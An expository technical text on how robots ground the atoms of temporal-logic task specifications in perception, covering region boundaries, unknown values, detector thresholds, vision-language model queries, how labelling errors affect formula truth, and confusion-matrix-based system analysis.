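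Instructions that ask for a number of objects cause a similar problem. One of the worked examples in LIMP's prompt is an instruction to bring two beers to the couch, one after the other. Its formula contains the atom pick[beer] twice but does not require the second beer to be different from the first. If there were only one beer on the table, the robot could satisfy the formula by fetching it, putting it back and fetching it again.

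### Things the robot has not seen

LIMP can bind a phrase only to something in the pictures from its tour. If the other robot was not there at the time, the detector finds nothing and S is empty. When a goal such as the whiteboard is missing, no place on the map makes near[whiteboard] true, so the planner finds no path and the user learns that something is wrong. But when the robot to be avoided is missing, near[robot] is false everywhere, like the ladder atom that had no sensor behind it, and the planner returns a path without warning the user. Likewise, "every television" covers only the televisions that the camera saw.

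Boteanu and colleagues handle a missing object by making its appearance an explicit assumption. Their robot translates an instruction into LTL and tries to build a controller that succeeds whatever happens around it. For "pick up the blue cube", no such controller exists if a blue cube might never appear. The program then finds an assumption that would make the task possible, such as that a blue cube will eventually appear, and asks the user to accept or reject it. If the user accepts, the program adds the assumption to the specification, as part of what Jackson calls E, the description of the environment.

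### After the robot has moved something

LIMP assumes that nothing changes between the tour and the task, but a robot that fetches and carries objects breaks this assumption each time it moves one. In Quartey's example, a robot takes a blue ball from under a garden table and leaves it beside a conifer. The next instruction is to collect the ball and put it on the table. A system that still uses the original map will look for the ball under the table.

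Quartey's second system, REALM, updates the map between instructions. It represents the garden as about 6.1 million small coloured blobs, each with a position, shape and opacity, from which a program can render a picture from any angle. A registry gives the ball a permanent ID, blue_ball_obj0, and records which blobs belong to it, and those blobs move when the ball does. An early selection rule gave the ball 724 blobs, 470 of them centred outside a box fitted around it, so moving the ball would also have moved pieces of the table and the ground. The final rule assigns it 254 blobs.

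After planning the first task, REALM moves the ball's blobs to the position where the plan releases it. An image generator then produces the view a camera would have afterwards, including the patch of ground that the ball had hidden, and REALM adjusts the affected part of the scene to match. If the result passes consistency checks, it becomes the current map, and REALM keeps the old one as history. For the second instruction, REALM detects the objects again in the new map. It found the ball 1.9 cm from the predicted position and 3.7 m from the original one, and identified it as the same ball.

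This result shows only that REALM's bookkeeping is consistent, because the robot's movements were simulated and the detector searched pictures rendered from the updated map, where REALM itself had put the ball. If a real gripper had dropped the ball halfway, the map would still show it beside the conifer, and the detector would still find it there. A plan would also not reveal that something else, such as a dog, had moved the ball. Quartey acknowledges that using the system on a physical robot would require new observations to correct the map. REALM can use real camera images instead of generated ones, but the study did not test this.

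### Where the kitchen ends

A ball has a surface, but a kitchen in an open-plan flat may have no clear edge. Suppose a combined kitchen and living area is 8 m long and 5 m wide, and let x be the distance in metres from the wall behind the stove. A counter stands at x = 3. The kitchen tiles continue under a row of stools to x = 4, where the wooden floor of the living area begins. An engineer could reasonably define the kitchen as x ≤ 3 or as x ≤ 4.

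Ben is cooking at x = 0.5, so person_in_kitchen is true throughout under both definitions. The robot drives from the hall door to its charger, passing between the counter and the dining table.

| Step | Robot's position (x, y) in metres | In kitchen if x ≤ 3 | In kitchen if x ≤ 4 | Kitchen rule at this step, x ≤ 3 | Kitchen rule at this step, x ≤ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6.0, 0.5) | false | false | true | true |
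| 1 | (4.8, 1.0) | false | false | true | true |
| 2 | (3.6, 2.0) | false | true | true | **false** |
| 3 | (3.6, 3.0) | false | true | true | **false** |
| 4 | (4.8, 4.0) | false | false | true | true |
| 5 | (6.0, 4.5) | false | false | true | true |

The path satisfies G ¬(robot_in_kitchen ∧ person_in_kitchen) if the kitchen's boundary is at the counter, but violates it at steps 2 and 3 if the boundary is a metre further out. Every measurement is exact in both cases, so a better sensor would not show which verdict is right.

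The boundary affects the other atom too. Suppose the robot is washing up at x = 1 when Ben sits down on a stool at x = 3.5. If the kitchen ends at the counter, he is outside it and the robot may continue, but if it ends where the tiles end, the rule is broken.

The larger kitchen is the safe choice for this rule, just as a label that covered too much was the safe choice for user data. But it makes "take the plates to the kitchen", or F robot_in_kitchen, easier to satisfy. The robot could stop at x = 3.9, on the wrong side of the counter, and count as having arrived. An engineer can avoid this by defining two atoms, one with x ≤ 3 for destinations and one with x ≤ 4 for prohibitions. The translator then has to choose between them according to whether the sentence treats the kitchen as a destination or a prohibited area.

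LIMP defines a region as everything within a distance θ of a point, which suits a toy or a fridge better than a room. The smaller kitchen measures 3 m by 5 m and its centre is at (1.5, 2.5), so θ has to be √(1.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 2.9 m to include the corners. The region then extends to x = 4.4, past both boundaries, and 1.4 m through the wall behind the stove. With θ = 1.5 m, the region stops at the counter but excludes all four corners, so Ben could stand in one of them without making person_in_kitchen true.

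The right boundary depends on what the householder is worried about. If the worry is hot fat, a robot on the far side of the counter does no harm. If the worry is people tripping over the robot while they carry plates to the table, the metre of tiles beyond the counter matters most. Most householders could say whether someone on a stool is in the kitchen, though few could give a value for x.

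## Turning sensor readings into true or false

Once the householder has set the kitchen's boundary, the robot has to find out whether anyone is inside it. Software must convert the camera's numbers into true or false at every step so that the formula can be evaluated. Before choosing that software, an engineer has to decide what the atom means. "A person is in the kitchen", "the camera shows a person in the kitchen" and "the robot can conclude that a person is in the kitchen" can have different truth values at the same moment.

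### State, observation and inference

Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, examined which tasks a formula can express when its atoms concern each of these. They start from the complete trace of a run,

x₁, u₁, y₁, x₂, u₂, y₂, …,

where each x is a state, u an action and y an observation. A robot has a record of its actions and observations, but usually not of the states. A task T is the set of complete traces that count as success.

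A condenser is a function c that maps each complete trace to a less detailed description. Sakçak and colleagues study three:

- one keeps only the states;
- one keeps only the actions and observations, which is the robot's own record;
- one replaces each step by the set of states that the record has not ruled out, called an information state or I-state.

A task can be stated in terms of what c keeps only if

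c⁻¹(c(T)) = T.

The test is to condense every successful run with c, then collect every run, successful or not, that condenses to one of the results. If the collection includes a failed run, c has discarded information the task depends on, and no formula over the condensed runs can express the task.

The kitchen rule fails this test for the flat's motion sensor. In one run the robot drives into an empty kitchen, and in another it drives in while Ben sits reading. The robot's actions and the sensor's readings are identical in both runs, but only the first run satisfies the rule. So no formula over this sensor's readings is equivalent to the rule.

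In the paper's example, a robot starts at one of two opposite corners of a symmetrical building with lit and dark cells. Its light sensor reads "light" or "indeterminate" in a lit cell, and "dark" or "indeterminate" in a dark one. The robot has to find out which side of the building it is on, and a single reading of "light" or "dark" is enough. This task passes the test for the record, and also for I-states, because the informative reading reduces the set of possible positions to one. It fails for states, because two runs with identical states can differ in whether the robot succeeds. In one run the robot gets a single "light" reading and succeeds, while in the other it passes through the same cells, reads "indeterminate" every time, and fails.

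The table adds three more of their examples.

| Task | Over states | Over the record | Over I-states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out which side of the building it is on | no | yes | yes |
| Visit the left end of a corridor, with no sensor and an unknown start | yes | no | no |
| Receive a reading with the wrong sign from a noisy distance sensor | no | yes | no |
| Keep returning to a goal, with a sensor that always detects the goal correctly | yes | yes | yes |

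Two robots in the corridor can have the same record, "right, right, right", even though only one of them succeeds. A robot that starts at the left end and always drives right succeeds immediately, while one that starts one cell to the right and drives the same way never does.

An I-state is computed from the record, so any task expressible by a formula over I-states is also expressible by one over the record. Sakçak and colleagues add that a task expressible over states and also over the record must be expressible over I-states, but their proof sketch overlooks a case. Suppose a robot without sensors is in one of two rooms and can only stay or switch rooms. The task "switch rooms at the first step" can be expressed over states (the first two rooms differ) and over the record (the first action was "switch"). But the robot never learns which room it is in, so its I-state always contains both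 rooms, and no formula over I-states can express the task.

The choice also changes what the same formula means. In the four-state model of the flat, s3 is the state in which the robot and a person are both in the kitchen, so the rule is G ¬s3. Over states, this means that s3 never occurs. Over I-states, the atom s3 is true whenever s3 is still possible, so G ¬s3 requires the robot always to be able to rule out s3. This stricter rule keeps the robot out of a kitchen it hasn't checked. A goal, however, becomes easier to satisfy over I-states. F s1 asks for the robot to be alone in the kitchen at some point, and over I-states it becomes true as soon as the robot might be alone there.

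### When the answer is unknown

Most software gives an atom only two values, so a missing detection has to count as either true or false. *WorldOracle* (2026), a benchmark that compares the predictions of world models with what real robots did, includes this rule for judging pictures of drawers: "If strong open cues are absent, treat the drawer as closed." The rule may be a sensible tie-breaker for scoring, but it makes "all drawers are closed" mean "no drawer shows strong signs of being open", which is also true of a picture in which a chair hides the drawers.

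*Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) adds a third value, unknown. For each atom P, it defines two others, K_P ("P is known to be true") and K_¬P ("P is known to be false"), and P is unknown when both are false. In the paper's example, a robot has to move whatever is in a closed drawer to a bin. Software that counted an unseen object as absent could declare the task finished immediately. The paper's system, BKLVA, includes "the drawer is known to be empty" in the goal, so the planner has to plan to look inside. The robot opens the drawer, finds a blue block and makes a new plan.

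Zhao and colleagues tested this in a simulated task built from real photographs, with GPT-4o supplying the truth values. Over ten runs, BKLVA emptied the drawer 80% of the time, while the best alternative, which also used GPT-4o but had no value for "unknown", did so 10% of the time. When everything was in view, both succeeded every time, though the alternative took about twice as many steps as necessary.

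In BKLVA, an atom that has become known never goes back to unknown. This suits a drawer that only the robot opens. In the flat, "nobody is in the kitchen" would stay known for hours after the robot's last look, so an engineer would have to add an expiry time. The kitchen rule could then become

G(robot_in_kitchen → K_¬person_in_kitchen),

which treats "unknown" like "occupied". For "take the tea to whoever is in the kitchen", the engineer would instead require K_person_in_kitchen before the robot sets off.

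In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) replace the three values with a probability. They ask a vision-language model (a model that takes pictures and text as input) whether an atom holds, and allow the answers "true", "false" and "null". They argue that the model won't be evenly split between "true" and "false" about something out of view, because its training questions were mostly about things in the picture. In one of their household tasks, a bowl is inside a cabinet, and a robot that trusts the model's answers keeps planning to drive to a bowl it can't see. In another, the model mistakes a radio behind the gripper for a book in the gripper.

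If "null" is the likeliest answer, they set p = 0.5. Otherwise,

p = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)).

The system then updates its belief β in the atom by multiplying the odds β/(1 − β) by the odds p/(1 − p). Starting from β = 0.5, a picture with p = 0.8 raises the belief to 0.8, and a second one raises it to 0.94. A "null" leaves the belief unchanged. The planner looks for a plan that works in every state of a set whose total probability exceeds a threshold the user chooses.

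The update counts every picture as independent evidence. Ten frames of the same coat on the same chair, each with p = 0.8, would give odds of more than a million to one that a person is there. An engineer using a fixed camera would therefore need to skip the update unless the view has changed. Several cameras would give independent views, but the engineer would have to combine them. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (2026) reports that the bottleneck in multi-view planning is extracting objects, states and relations from partly blocked views, not choosing actions.

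### A score, a threshold and a time window

The name of a perceptual atom usually hides three choices. Let s(o) be a score computed from an observation o, c a threshold and w the length of a time window. One common form is

p is true at time t if and only if max s(o_v) ≥ c, for v from t − w to t.

Replacing the maximum with an average, or with "at least three of the last five frames", would change when the atom is true.

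In the work of Pan and colleagues, an atom holds when its constraint function satisfies g(x) ≤ 0. This fits the same form, with the score −g(x), the threshold 0 and no window. The score depends on the state x, but a robot has only an estimate of x. If its position estimate can be off by 20 cm, the value of robot_in_kitchen is uncertain in a strip 40 cm wide along the boundary.

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh et al., 2026) keeps the margin by which a score passes or misses its threshold, called the robustness. For example, a robot must always keep a bowl at least 10 cm from a glass, and the distances at three steps are 14, 12 and 9 cm. The margins are 4, 2 and −1 cm. The robustness of G ("always") is the smallest margin, so the robot broke the rule by 1 cm. The controller uses the robustness to guide the robot, and the monitor can report which requirement failed, when and by how much. A margin in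 centimetres has a clear physical meaning, but a detector's confidence of 0.55 against a threshold of 0.5 gives a margin that doesn't measure how near the scene was to containing a person.

*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) treats atoms as instances of predicates with parameters, such as a target position for a robot arm. Each predicate f has its own labelling function L_f(s, x) ∈ {0, 1}, where x holds the parameters. Thresholds and windows could be parameters too. For example, person_in(kitchen, 0.3, 2 s) would show a reviewer the threshold and window, whereas such numbers appear only in the code for the satellite formula with dwCount.

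Software can also apply the time window after making a prediction or build it into the prediction itself. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compares two monitors that infer safety-relevant quantities from images of a road crossing with pedestrians. The first predicts only the current value of each quantity and assembles the history itself. The second predicts the scores of atoms that already include time. Both give statistically guaranteed bounds on the true score. The first gave tighter bounds over short windows, but the second's were up to four times tighter over long windows. For an atom such as "nobody has been in the kitchen for ten minutes", predicting the score directly may therefore be better, even though the score is harder to learn.

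### One person detector at two thresholds

Suppose an engineer records 1,000 frames from the kitchen camera, 200 of which contain a person, and runs a person detector on them. The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Frames | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Person there, atom true | 164 | 192 |
| Person there, atom false (miss) | 36 | 8 |
| Nobody there, atom true (false alarm) | 8 | 56 |
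| Nobody there, atom false | 792 | 744 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 can only turn "false" into "true", so misses fall from 18% to 4% of the frames with a person, while false alarms rise from 1% to 7% of the empty frames. Misses are the dangerous errors for the kitchen rule, so 0.3 is the better setting. For "say good morning when someone is in the kitchen", the engineer would probably choose 0.6.

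The share of the detector's "true" values that are correct depends on how often someone is in the kitchen. In the recording, 77% are correct at threshold 0.3 (192 of 248). At night, people may be in the kitchen in only 2% of frames. With the same error rates, the detector would flag about 19 of the 20 frames with a person and 69 of the 980 empty ones out of 1,000 night frames, so only 22% of its "true" values would be correct.

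A time window reduces misses only if the frames in it make different errors. Suppose the atom is true whenever any of the last five frames passes 0.6. If errors were independent, the chance of missing a person in all five frames would be 0.18⁵, or about 0.0002. But frames taken within a second are nearly identical. If all 36 misses are of Ben crouching behind the counter, the window finds him no more often than a single frame does. The window also prolongs each false alarm.

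### Questions to a vision-language model

A conventional detector recognises the categories it was trained on, whereas a vision-language model can answer a question about almost any atom. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) uses a template to turn each atom into a question, so (holding bowl) becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?" A planner then treats the answers as facts. The benchmark has a world of coloured blocks and a simulated household, each with tasks at three levels of difficulty.

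With blocks, the strongest models rarely made mistakes. InternVL3 78B, an open model, answered at least 95% of the questions correctly for each of the five predicates. The household questions were much harder. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-5.2, which Merler and colleagues added in a later version of the paper.

| Household predicate | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
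|---|---|---|---|
| holding | 86 | 95 | 98 |
| on top of | 84 | 94 | 94 |
| inside | 67 | 94 | 88 |
| next to | 52 | 64 | 73 |
| open | 59 | 53 | 53 |
| reachable | 49 | 42 | 63 |

GPT-5.2's answers about what was open or reachable were little more informative than a coin toss, which would get 50% on average. Part of the problem may be that the simulator applies a fixed rule for terms like "next to", which a short question doesn't convey. Distances are also hard to judge from a single picture. Asking models to reason step by step before answering did not consistently help.

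These figures cover only atoms about things the robot could see at the time. For anything out of view, the simulator supplied the true value or the planner kept the old one, and a robot in a real flat would have no simulator. Even with this help, planners that relied on the models' answers solved only 5% of the household tasks, compared with 46% of the blocks tasks, partly because one attempt can need up to 120 answers.

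Asking one question per atom is slow. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) instead has a model write a single symbolic description of the scene, using only the declared types and predicates. This avoids hundreds of questions, but an atom omitted by mistake may be hard to distinguish from one the model classified as false.

Many atoms describe the result of an action, such as "the peg is in the hole". *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how well 13 models can judge whether a robot succeeded at a task, using 2,197 recordings from 14 sources. Models are scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 77%. Existing models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from.

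Scores depended mostly on what a viewer had to see to judge the outcome. Models did well when an object visibly moved to the wrong place. When success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way in, no model exceeded 60% on the assembly tasks. The models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and longer reasoning did not remove this bias. Cropping the recording to the part that shows the outcome raised the best score by about two percentage points. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and would probably score higher, but they would have only the same recordings. A force sensor in the gripper may be a better binding for "the peg is in the hole" than any question about a video.

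To get a warning before something goes wrong, an engineer also has to decide how many earlier images to give the model. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, found no setting that was always best. Whether earlier images and data about the robot's state helped depended on the model and on whether the aim was a correct judgement, reliable confidence or an early warning.

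### Distances between pictures

Some conditions are easier to show than to describe. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define atoms by example pictures. A neural network called an encoder turns every picture into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes get nearby lists. An atom then consists of

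- a set of target embeddings, computed from the example pictures;
- a distance function d;
- a threshold ε and the direction of the comparison;
- an aggregator, such as the minimum, which combines the distances to the several targets.

If the atom tests whether the minimum distance from the current picture to the examples is at most ε, it is true when the picture is within ε of at least one example. G, F, U and the other operators work as in LTL.

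The paper illustrates this with example pictures of a gripper that is not holding an object and an ε of 0.409. In four successive frames, the smallest distance is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The atom is true in the first three frames because the distance is below ε. It is false in the last, where the gripper has closed on the object, so G "not holding" is false.

Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold ε in two ways, both using recorded runs in which someone has labelled whether the condition holds in each frame. The first picks the ε with the best F1 score. The second limits misses with conformal prediction, which ConformalNL2LTL also uses, but to choose atoms. Each recorded run's score is the largest distance at which the condition still held. With 19 runs and a tolerated error rate of 10%, ε is the 18th smallest score. For a new run of the same kind, the probability that every frame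 in which the condition holds will be within ε is at least 90%.

In a test with a simulated car that had to reach a goal area, the atom with the F1 threshold was true in 83% of the frames in which the car was in the area, and 87% of its "true" values were correct. With the conformal threshold, these figures were 93% and 79%. So for every 100 frames with the car in the goal area, switching to the conformal threshold reduced misses from 17 to 7 but increased false alarms from about 12 to about 25.

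In three simulated environments with robot arms, the method's average F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for two earlier methods based on embeddings. Scores ranged from 0.59 for sorting blocks into boxes to 0.96 for picking up and placing an object. On recordings of real robots, the method scored 0.81 and Qwen2-VL scored 0.39. However, the test had only five episodes, and the Qwen2-VL model was a weak baseline, a 2024 model with two billion parameters. The method got the order of events right in four of the five episodes. In the fifth, pictures from different phases of the task had overlapping embeddings, so no threshold could separate them.

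An atom of this kind depends only on the observation, so two situations that produce the same picture always get the same value. The distance also reflects everything else the encoder registers, such as lighting. If the example pictures show Ben in the kitchen by day, a picture of a visitor there at night could be further from them than a picture of the empty kitchen at noon. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people find the atoms hard to interpret and that the atoms work only where the encoder separates the relevant conditions.

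### Mannequins, reflections and people behind glass

Ben keeps a dressmaker's mannequin in a corner of the kitchen. Suppose the detector scores it 0.88, and scores Ben 0.34 when he crouches behind the counter. Any threshold low enough to detect Ben also detects the mannequin, so choosing a threshold can't settle what counts as a person. The householder has to decide that, and the definition "some part of a living person's body" excludes the mannequin. But the detector was trained on pictures that other people labelled, perhaps by a different rule. If it counts the mannequin as a person, the atom will be true day and night, and the robot will never enter the kitchen. The engineer could require movement, but this would bring back the error that let the robot in while Ben sat reading.

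A reflection of Ben's face in the oven door is harder to classify. If he is in the living area, the software has found a real person but may work out the wrong position for him. If he is standing in the kitchen behind the robot, the correct value is "true", but the reflection may be the only evidence that he is there, so software that ignored all reflections could miss him.

When a neighbour stands on the balcony behind a glass door, a detector is correct to report "person", but the atom "person in the kitchen" is false. The detector's output covers only the "person" part of the atom, so another program has to determine which side of the glass the neighbour is on.

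With a vision-language model, the engineer can put the definition into the question: "Is a living person inside the kitchen, not counting anyone on the other side of a window?" The engineer would have to measure the accuracy again for that wording. If example pictures define the atom instead, the engineer could add a separate atom for the mannequin and use person ∧ ¬mannequin in the rule. That formula can be false while Ben is in the kitchen, because both atoms may be true when he stands next to the mannequin. It might be simpler to move the mannequin to the bedroom and add to the environment assumptions that the kitchen never contains one.

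## How labelling errors change the truth of a formula

No detector gives person_in_kitchen the right value at every step. Some wrong values don't change whether a formula is true. Others make it false when the robot has kept the rule, which is a nuisance, or true when the robot has broken it, which is dangerous. An engineer can often prevent the dangerous case by choosing whether the detector errs towards reporting a person who isn't there or missing one who is.

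### The polarity rule

Let p be an atom as its author means it, and p′ the version the system computes. We call p′ wide if it is true at every step where p is true, and narrow if it is true only at steps where p is true.

Negation (¬) is the only basic LTL operator that reverses the direction of a change in truth value. With the others (∧, ∨, X, F, G and U), changing a part of the formula from false to true can change the whole from false to true, but never from true to false. This follows from the definitions that Tumova and colleagues give. For example, F ψ needs only one step at which ψ is true, so making ψ true at another step cannot make F ψ false.

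To find out which way an atom should err, one therefore counts the negations around it, after rewriting a → b as ¬a ∨ b. An atom inside an even number of negations (including none) occurs positively, and an atom inside an odd number occurs negatively. This gives the polarity rule:

- If p occurs only positively, a narrow p′ is safe.
- If p occurs only negatively, a wide p′ is safe.
- If p occurs both ways, the formula needs a narrow version in the positive places and a wide version in the negative ones.

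"Safe" means that the intended formula is true on every run where the computed formula is true. The computed formula may still be false on a run that satisfies the intended formula.

| Formula | How the person atom occurs | Safe version | Error that can hide a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬(robot_in_kitchen ∧ person_in_kitchen) | negatively | wide | a miss |
| light_on U person_present | positively | narrow | a false alarm |
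| G(person_present ↔ light_on) | both ways | one of each | either |

In the kitchen formula, a single negation covers both atoms, so both should be defined broadly. For robot_in_kitchen, the definition should include the arm and add a margin for errors in the robot's estimate of its position.

The formula for "keep the light on until a person arrives" has no negation, so person_present should be defined narrowly to avoid false detections. Suppose a curtain moves at step 2, the detector reports a person, and the controller switches the light off. Ben arrives at step 5. The formula is true according to the detector's labels, but the light was off for three steps before anyone came. If the detector had instead missed a person, the light would only have stayed on longer than necessary.

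An engineer can use one person detector for both rules by running it at two thresholds, a low one for person_possible and a high one for person_certain. Likewise, the two kitchen boundaries are a narrow and a wide version of one atom, x ≤ 3 for destinations and x ≤ 4 for prohibitions.

Two versions can make a formula impossible to satisfy. The last formula in the table requires the light to be on exactly when someone is present. With both versions in place it becomes

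G((person_possible → light_on) ∧ (light_on → person_certain)).

While the detector's score lies between the two thresholds, person_possible is true and person_certain is false, so the light must be both on and off. Swapping the versions would make the formula satisfiable again, but its truth would no longer guarantee that the light matched Ben's presence.

A version that is true more often than the real atom is not necessarily wide. At threshold 0.3, the kitchen detector reported a person more often than one was there, but it still missed a few people, and the kitchen rule had no protection in those frames. Real detectors are wide or narrow only most of the time, so the next step is to find out how long they stay that way.

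### Misses add up

Suppose the robot waits outside while Ben cooks and drives in as soon as person_in_kitchen is false. The camera takes 10 frames a second, and the detector misses Ben in 2% of them, independently from frame to frame. The probability of at least one miss within a minute is

1 − 0.98^600 ≈ 0.999995.

A detector that is right 98% of the time therefore lets the robot in almost at once. False alarms add up in the same way for atoms that should be narrow. If the detector reports a person in 1% of empty frames, the light that should stay on until someone arrives goes off within a minute (600 frames) with probability 1 − 0.99^600, or 99.8%.

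The usual remedy is to make the atom false only after several misses in a row. If it takes three, and the errors are independent, the probability that such a run starts at any given point is 0.02³, or 0.000008. A minute contains about 600 such points, so the probability that the robot drives in falls to about 0.5%. Over an hour of cooking, it is still about 25%. Requiring five misses reduces the hourly probability to about one in 9,000.

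These figures hold only if misses are independent, which they are not when the counter hides Ben for many frames. Suppose that after a miss, the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9, while the overall miss rate stays at 2%. Misses then come in episodes that last ten frames on average and start about 1.2 times a minute. Since 81% of the episodes last at least three frames, the robot drives in within a minute with probability 63% instead of 0.5%. Requiring five misses in a row only reduces this to about 55%.

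A longer window helps if it outlasts the occlusion. If Ben crouches behind the counter for a minute, the atom has to stay true for more than a minute without a detection, so the robot also waits that long after every real departure.

Persistent errors can be less harmful than independent ones. Without any filter, the robot that enters at the first miss would enter within a minute with probability 71% if errors persist, compared with almost 100% if they are independent. Assuming independence can therefore overstate or understate the risk, depending on whether a single error is enough to break the rule or a run of errors is needed.

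The miss rate per frame also doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted reconnaissance robot, includes a test plan that measures the share of encounters in which the detector finds the object. Frames from the same encounter are correlated, so counting each as a separate success would exaggerate the evidence. The plan also requires testers to define beforehand how soon a detection must come to count as timely.

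### From a confusion matrix to a probability

A robot that acts on wrong atoms ends up in different places than it would with correct ones, which affects what happens next. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) account for this feedback in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They start from a classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer in each true situation, and build a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on every transition.

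In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells towards a stretch of sidewalk beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is standing there, the car must stop at cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop there, and it must never stop earlier. At each step the car's classifier gives one of three answers with these probabilities:

| Answer | Pedestrian there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
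| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The controller treats the latest answer as true. After "pedestrian" it steers towards a stop at cell 56, after "object" it slows down to one cell per step and keeps going, and after "empty" it speeds up to the maximum. The construction has four steps:

1. Fix what is really on the sidewalk, say a pedestrian.
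2. For every position and speed of the car and every possible answer, look up the position and speed that the controller produces next.
3. Give that transition the probability of the answer, taken from the pedestrian column. If two answers lead to the same next state, add their probabilities.
4. Use a probabilistic model checker to compute the probability that a path through the chain satisfies the formula.

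Take a car that starts at the maximum speed of 10 cells per step. Braking by one each step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, exactly the distance it has. For the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" both make it brake, with a combined probability of 12/15. At the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability that it stops correctly is therefore

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895,

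or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point in the wrong place.) A classifier that recognises two pedestrians in three thus gives a car that stops for one in eleven. At lower speeds the car can recover from an early mistake, so the probability is higher.

The chain samples the classifier's errors independently at each step. If the classifier instead gave the same answer throughout the approach, the car would stop 67% of the time, whenever that answer was "pedestrian". The true figure for a real camera probably lies between 9% and 67%, and the confusion matrix alone can't narrow that range.

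Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's precision (the share of "pedestrian" answers that are right) and its recall (the share of pedestrians it recognises). Raising recall while lowering precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but less likely to drive past other objects as required. The polarity rule explains this trade-off. The pedestrian atom is negative in "stop if there is a pedestrian" and positive in "do not stop if there is none", so a missed pedestrian can lead the car to violate the first requirement, and a false detection can lead it to violate the second.

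### Matrices for atoms

An ordinary confusion matrix counts objects, but the truth of a formula depends on which atomic propositions (atoms) are true. Suppose three pedestrians are waiting and the detector finds each one with probability 0.64, independently. It finds all three only 26% of the time but at least one 95% of the time, and one is enough to make "there is a pedestrian" true. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore indexes the matrix's rows and columns by sets of true atoms, such as {pedestrian, obstacle}. It also builds a separate matrix for each 10-metre range of distances, because detectors do worse on distant objects.

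One test used YOLOv3, a 2018 object detector, on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives that it had not been trained on. Within 10 metres, it found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%). Counted by atoms instead of individual pedestrians, it was right in 22 of the 81 frames whose only true atom was "there is a pedestrian" (27%). The probability that the car met its requirements was only about 20%, even at a maximum speed of one cell per step. In simulations of better detectors, this probability came close to 100% once the pedestrian detection rate passed 99%.

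A chapter of Badithela's thesis, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, repeats the analysis with PointPillars, a detector that uses laser scans, and points out a flaw in matrices that group objects only by distance. A pedestrian crossing in front of the car and another standing behind it may both be in the same 10-metre band. If the detector finds only the one behind, "there is a pedestrian" is true and the matrix records a success, although the car may hit the one in front.

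The chapter's remedy is to divide each band into patches about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a car, and evaluate the atom in every patch. For pedestrians within 10 metres, the three ways of counting give these results, which I have computed from the chapter's matrices:

| What counts as one case | Share the detector got right |
|---|---|
| one pedestrian | 64% |
| the atom "there is a pedestrian" for the whole band | 72% |
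| the atom "there is a pedestrian" for one patch | 65% |

The 72% figure is the most favourable but the least relevant to the car. The rows use the same detector outputs and differ only in the binding of the atom used in the test.

An engineer can also work backwards from the reliability required of the whole car to the detection rate it needs. In the chapter's example, a car approaching a crosswalk d units away, with d between 1 and 10, must stop for a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). The required detection rate is then 1.02 − 0.063d or 0.6, whichever is larger. At d = 1, the car must stop at least 89% of the time, so its detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians.

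### When the error rates themselves are uncertain

A confusion matrix is an estimate from a finite test. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applied the method to a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. It used 11,108 test samples and, according to Badithela's chapter, added confidence intervals.

Repeated steps magnify the uncertainty in an estimated error rate. The kitchen detector at threshold 0.3 missed 8 of 200 people, or 4%. With so few cases, the data are compatible with a true miss rate from about 2% to 8%. If the robot enters after three misses in a row and the errors are independent, its probability of entering within a minute is 0.5% at the lower end of that range and 25% at the upper end.

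One matrix can also hide very different conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that the taxiing network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would give about 73%, which is wrong for both. They therefore build a separate chain for each condition and join the chains in sequence. For a bright stretch of taxiway followed by a dark one, the probability of leaving the permitted area is

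b_bright + A_bright b_dark,

where b holds the probability of an error during a stretch for each starting state, and A holds the probabilities of finishing the stretch safely in each state. They also derive bounds that hold for any order of the conditions, since nobody knows in advance when a cloud will pass.

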